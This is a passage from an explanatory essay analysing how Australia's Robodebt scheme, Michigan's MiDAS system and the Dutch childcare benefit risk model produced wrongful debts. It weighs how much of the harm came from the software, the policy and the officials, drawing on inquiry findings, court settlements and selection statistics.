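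Henman also describes a matching bug. If an employer appeared under its trading name in the benefit records and its registered name in the tax records, the program counted one job as two and doubled the person's income. Nobody intended this, and better name matching would have prevented it without any change in policy. By contrast, the department chose to average incomes, and it could do so without the new software. From July 2015, while the system was still in development, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies.

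Two former students challenged their debts with help from Victoria Legal Aid. In the Masterton case, a debt of more than A$3,700 fell to about A$600 within a week of the legal filing, then to nothing when the department accepted the income originally declared. In the Amato case, the department had claimed just over A$3,200 plus a 10 per cent penalty, and had already taken a tax refund of about A$1,700. Once she sued, it asked her employers for her pay records and reduced the debt to A$1.48. In November 2019 the Federal Court ruled that the debt had no lawful basis, after the government conceded this.

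### What officials knew

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor compliant with the Social Security Act. Officials had received warnings before the scheme began, according to the commission's account, which the Federal Court of Australia quotes at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the proposal would need new legislation. By March, the version prepared for Cabinet said no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, failed to ask why the warning about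 legislation had disappeared.

The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically changed it. The scheme continued for almost three more years. The government had planned to save A$4.77 billion, according to Moynihan. The commission put the savings achieved at about A$406 million, while Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the costs to government agencies at A$971 million.

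The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corruption. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

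In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement and the refund or cancellation of debts. The new settlement covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, which broadly means that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on that claim. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt had materially contributed. The judge said many deaths connected to the debts had been documented. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that fixed payments should reach eligible people between October 2026 and March 2027, while individually assessed claims will take until at least mid-2028.

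### Whether the technology failed

Van den Hengel blamed the policy and told Graycar and Masters that the technology "did what it was asked very effectively". Henman found that the algorithm "failed to correctly apply the law". Both were right about averaging, because the program correctly carried out a rule that misapplied the law. But Van den Hengel's defence does not cover the matching bug.

Glenn's report came closer to clearing the system. It found that the program could calculate a debt accurately if the recipient entered complete income records, and that its debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. But the department had chosen to stop collecting information from employers, so it was partly responsible for the gaps. Glenn also objected to critics' use of a 20 per cent error rate. The figure was the share of people who turned out to have no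 debt after the department contacted them, and it had been about the same under the old manual process. The correction is fair, but it doesn't show how many of the debts in the other 80 per cent were too high. Whiteford reports that nearly 70 per cent of the debts raised involved full or partial averaging. Glenn's finding about the arithmetic is still sound, but his report is less reassuring about the scheme as a whole, because it did not examine the policy behind it and an official had misled the investigation.

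In 2021, Whiteford called the fiasco intentional, while Graycar and Masters saw no evidence of "evil intent from the outset". The later inquiries support Whiteford on the method, because officials deliberately chose to average income and to make recipients find the evidence. The inquiries do not show that everyone involved knew the scheme was unlawful, and the anti-corruption inquiry examined only particular events. In an early paper, Henman called Robodebt a political project dressed up as technical efficiency, and later argued that it was not a failure of technology at all. Henman's argument explains why the government adopted a bad rule, but the rule still produced wrong sums.

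In the statement from the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, van den Hengel understates what the automation added by blaming the human motive behind it. Without employer checks, staff processed 100,000 discrepancies by hand in about a year, five times the old number. The automated system was meant to handle almost eight times as many as that. Dropping the checks therefore accounts for part of the increase in scale, and the software for the rest.

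### What would have prevented the harm

MiDAS's false fraud findings were a cause of the harm, because innocent Michigan claimants would have owed no penalty without them. The policy was also a cause. If the agency had needed evidence of intent before imposing a penalty, the same flags would have led to inquiries instead of bills. Adding staff would not have been enough, because a person following the same logic tree would also treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The import fault best fits a simple account of broken technology, but even there an examiner who telephoned Kester before accusing him would probably have found the mistake.

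Correct findings would not have removed all the hardship. Somebody who deliberately hid wages and received $1,000 too much would still have faced a penalty of up to $4,000, and whether that is too harsh does not depend on the software. Mendyk had signed a judgment admitting fraud, but she later told the court that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake. If it was a mistake, a correct finding would have required her to repay the benefits but not to pay a penalty of $22,702.

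In Robodebt, a correct calculation would have put the Amato debt at A$1.48 from the start. The department would have reached the same figure if it had treated the average only as a reason to check with her employers. She was harmed only because the sum was wrong and the department accepted it as proof. Some other recipients did owe money. The 2026 settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debts were at least as large as the amounts the government had recovered from them. Accurate figures would still have left them with a debt, and perhaps with a debt collector. Accuracy alone would not have made the scheme lawful either, because an average did not prove a debt even when it happened to give the right amount.

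Checks by staff would have protected people in Amato's position, but the department had abandoned them to save money. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, staff would have needed about 39 years to check the cases the department expected to open in 2016–17.

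## How Dutch parents were selected and made to repay

Robodebt did much of its damage because the department had dropped staff checks. In the Netherlands, officials decided every case that the risk classification model selected, but many families still ended up with ruinous debts. To explain why, this section follows an application through the system and identifies whether the model, an official or the law decided what happened at each step.

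### From application to risk score

Dutch parents who work or study can claim childcare benefit. It covers a third of the cost for families with high incomes and up to 96 per cent for those with low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), so parents always pay some of it themselves. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, using the parents' own figures for income and hours of care, and settles the final amount after the year ends. At this stage a computer calculates the amount using rules set by law.

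From April 2013 to November 2019, the authority ran the model once a month, before the payments went out. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, described the model in a letter to parliament. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. The authority sent officials the highest-scoring new applications and changes, as many as they had time to check.

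Employees built the model in 2013. They proposed indicators such as income, household type, earlier benefit debts and the distance between home and childcare. They also supplied thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model gave most weight to the indicators that best separated the correct applications from the incorrect ones. For example, officials had found more errors among parents who paid only a small share of the childcare cost themselves, so a small share raised the score. The authority later retrained the model on new examples, some chosen at random and others by the model itself.

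"Incorrect" in these examples meant that an official had judged the application incorrect. The letter admits that officials wrongly cut benefits when parents didn't send documents or when the authority failed to record them properly. Training on cases like these could have led the model to rate similar parents as risky. COMPAS has the same weakness, because it uses arrests as a measure of crime.

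### Dutch citizenship as a risk factor

One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The authority included it partly because of a benefit fraud involving Bulgarians at the time, and partly because staff said they found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as a "yes". A "no" raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators, but could never lead to selection on its own, according to a later letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022).

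In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine. Amnesty called the practice racial profiling because it treated people of some nationalities as more likely to break the rules. The government replied to Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is a weak defence, because a Swedish mother could get a higher risk score than a Dutch mother whose application was otherwise identical.

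The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the authority's documentation described as a way to tell how long the person had been in the country. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis that accompanied the 2022 letter, reports that the median age of these numbers was 2 years among parents selected for checks and 28 years among all recipients.

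The authority removed the citizenship indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. In one month of 2019, people without Dutch nationality still made up 21.2 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring applicants, compared with 4.5 per cent of the rest. They also made up 21 per cent of parents selected between 2015 and 2019, compared with 4 per cent of all recipients. The two comparisons cover different groups, because a high score did not always lead to a check, but they suggest that the other indicators carried much of the same information as citizenship. Selected applicants earned an average of €14,948 a year, compared with €38,485 for all recipients, and 23 per cent had a partner, compared with 86 per cent of all recipients.

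Some of this pattern has an innocent explanation. Poorer parents receive larger benefits, so they are more exposed to large overpayments. The analysis could not isolate the effect of any single indicator, because the model combined them and their weights kept changing.

### How much more often the authority checked foreign parents

In its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) examined records of everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 or 2018. It counted people as being of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, even alongside a Dutch one, or if their records suggested that they had immigrated after 1988, and compared them with everyone else.

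In 2014, people of foreign descent were about twice as likely to face a check of any kind. The ratios for particular methods, from the summary, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, were mostly much higher:

| Treatment by the tax authority | Ratio in 2014 | Ratio in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
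| Selection because the benefit was large | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| Group investigations | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |

Under the equal treatment law the institute applied, a large or persistent difference is enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, and the authority must then justify the difference. The reason for the difference does not matter at that stage, so the ratios show how unequally the checks were distributed but not how much nationality itself added to the risk score.

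The table also shows that selection could be unequal without a statistical model. The rule for large benefits selected claims above a certain amount, yet it picked out people of foreign descent more than five times as often in 2014. The ratio was highest for group investigations, in which officials looked into childcare agencies suspected of organising fraud and could then check all the parents who used them. Officials also searched directly by nationality. Amnesty describes a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians that led the authority to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

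### What officials did with a selected application

The officials who reviewed an application did not know its score or why the model had selected it. They asked the parent for evidence and checked it against the legal conditions. A new applicant received nothing until the officials had finished, which sometimes took months. A parent already on the benefit kept receiving the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

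Officials carried out 26,054 of these childcare checks between 2014 and 2019, according to *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a count by the benefits agency. They stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of cases, reduced it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent.

This does not mean the model was right 63 per cent of the time. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases where the benefit stopped, officials had written to ask for information but had not sent a reminder. If a parent had not replied in full, the law required officials to send a reminder and set a further deadline before stopping the benefit. Some of the supposed errors may therefore have been only unanswered letters.

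The agency later studied a sample of these files in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). In 600 childcare cases the model had selected, 67 parents objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them succeeded. Their success shows that a human check was a weak safeguard, but 46 out of 67 is not an overall error rate, because parents who object are more likely than others to have a good case.

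### How a small error became a year's debt

Article 26 of the law on income-related benefits required the authority to reclaim any overpayment in full. Until October 2019, officials could treat an entire claim as unjustified, and therefore overpaid, if some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of her own share, according to a second letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021). The Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefit cases, had accepted this all-or-nothing reading but abandoned it that month. An amended Article 26 now lets the authority consider the consequences for the parent.

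Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and a mother qualifies for 90 per cent of it. She receives €10,800 and should pay the other €1,200 herself, but pays only €1,000. A proportional benefit would cover 90 per cent of the €11,800 actually paid, or €10,620, so she would owe €180. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she owed the full €10,800, 60 times as much. A wealthier parent who received a third of the cost would have owed about €4,000 for the same mistake, so the harshest debts fell on the parents least able to pay them.

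Officials also had a reason to look for such mistakes. Amnesty reports that the authority had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost.

### The fraud label and payment plans

Parents who could not repay at once could spread the debt over 24 months. In the example, that would be €450 a month, more than a third of the average income of the applicants the model selected. Parents who could not afford this could ask for a personal plan based on what they could pay. Under such a plan, the authority would write off part of the debt.

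Officials refused a parent's request for a personal plan if they decided that the debt was due to "intent or gross negligence". They were supposed to judge each case individually, but Amnesty, citing the parliamentary inquiry of 2020, explains that they applied the label by default to suspected fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 or had received over €10,000 in a year. In the example, a proportionate debt of €180 would fall below the €3,000 threshold, while the €10,800 debt is above it. The all-or-nothing approach could therefore create a debt so large that officials would count its size as evidence of bad faith.

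Amnesty writes that labelled parents could no longer pay in instalments. The institute says they lost only the personal plan and could still use the 24-month plan, which was open to everyone. For a poor family, the difference may have been small. The authority could take money from wages or bank accounts and seize possessions, and the December 2021 letter admits that parents who were refused a personal plan could fall below subsistence level. In some cases, the authority also refused to take part in voluntary debt settlements because of the label.

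The model selected 20,022 people for childcare checks. Of these, 2,023 later received the label, which the model did not assign.

### How many victims came through the model

Of those 20,022 people, the compensation agency has recognised 4,451 as victims. The government has not published matching counts for the other routes, but the model's maximum share can be roughly estimated. Amnesty reports that 19,000 parents had received at least €30,000 in compensation by June 2021. The final number of victims cannot be lower than that, so the model's recorded selections directly included fewer than a quarter of them.

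This limit has several weaknesses. Records for 2013 are incomplete, and a parent whom the model selected may have been harmed through a different check. The model may also have indirectly influenced group investigations. In December 2021 the government told parliament that these investigations did not use the model, but corrected itself four months later. A screening team that helped start the investigations had received the risk scores and could pass them on. Nobody has established how many investigations would have gone differently without the scores.

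The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. It has since finished assessing their cases, but some parents are still claiming compensation for further losses.

### Discrimination in the model and harshness in the law

Amnesty argues that discrimination was part of the model's design. The use of citizenship and the parliamentary inquiry of 2024 both support this. The inquiry's criticisms, listed in the benefits agency's study, include breaches of the right to equal treatment and the lack of any statistical correction for bias. Amnesty described the model as a small but important part of the scandal, alongside harsh rules and officials who ignored warnings.

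The government's account focuses more on what happened after selection. In this account, the model selected applications with a high chance of error, and strict application of the law then turned errors into large debts. The agency's study supports part of this account. It compared parents selected by the model with parents selected because their benefit was large, and found no sign that officials treated the model's group more harshly. Recognised victims made up 146 of the 500 people sampled from the model's group and 145 of the 500 sampled from the comparison group.

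Those figures cannot show whether the model's selections lost their benefits more often in the first place, because the agency deliberately took equal numbers of cases from each outcome, such as benefits stopped, reduced or left unchanged. The agency also did not reassess whether the decisions were right. It did find one difference unfavourable to the model. Officials marked 233 of 600 parents in the model's group for a manual check of every later change, compared with 186 of 600 in the other group.

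The two accounts are compatible. The strict rules explain why a check could ruin a family, and the selection methods help explain why so many of the ruined families were poor or foreign. Treating parents equally after selection does not make the selection fair, just as a fair trial does not excuse police who stop only foreigners.

### Whether a better model would have helped

A perfect model would not have helped the mother who paid €200 too little. Her application contained an error, so a correct score would still have sent it to an official, who would still have reclaimed €10,800. A more accurate model would probably have found more parents like her. A proportionate repayment rule would have reduced her debt to €180 even with the same score, so the policy was a cause of the harm in her case.

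By contrast, when a parent had made no mistake but the authority lost her documents, the wrong score and the careless check both caused her to lose her benefit. A correct low score would have kept her application away from the officials, and a more careful check would have cleared it. But a better score would have protected her only from selection by this model, and she might still have lost her benefit after a group investigation or a check on large claims.

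Unequal selection was also a harm in itself. It would have done far less damage if the debts had been proportionate, but parents without Dutch nationality would still have faced more checks and longer waits for their money. If the scores had been perfectly accurate, nationality would not have counted against a parent whose application was correct. The groups might still have faced different numbers of checks if one made errors more often than the other. The authority's records can't show whether that was the case, because they count a parent who never answered a letter as having made an error.
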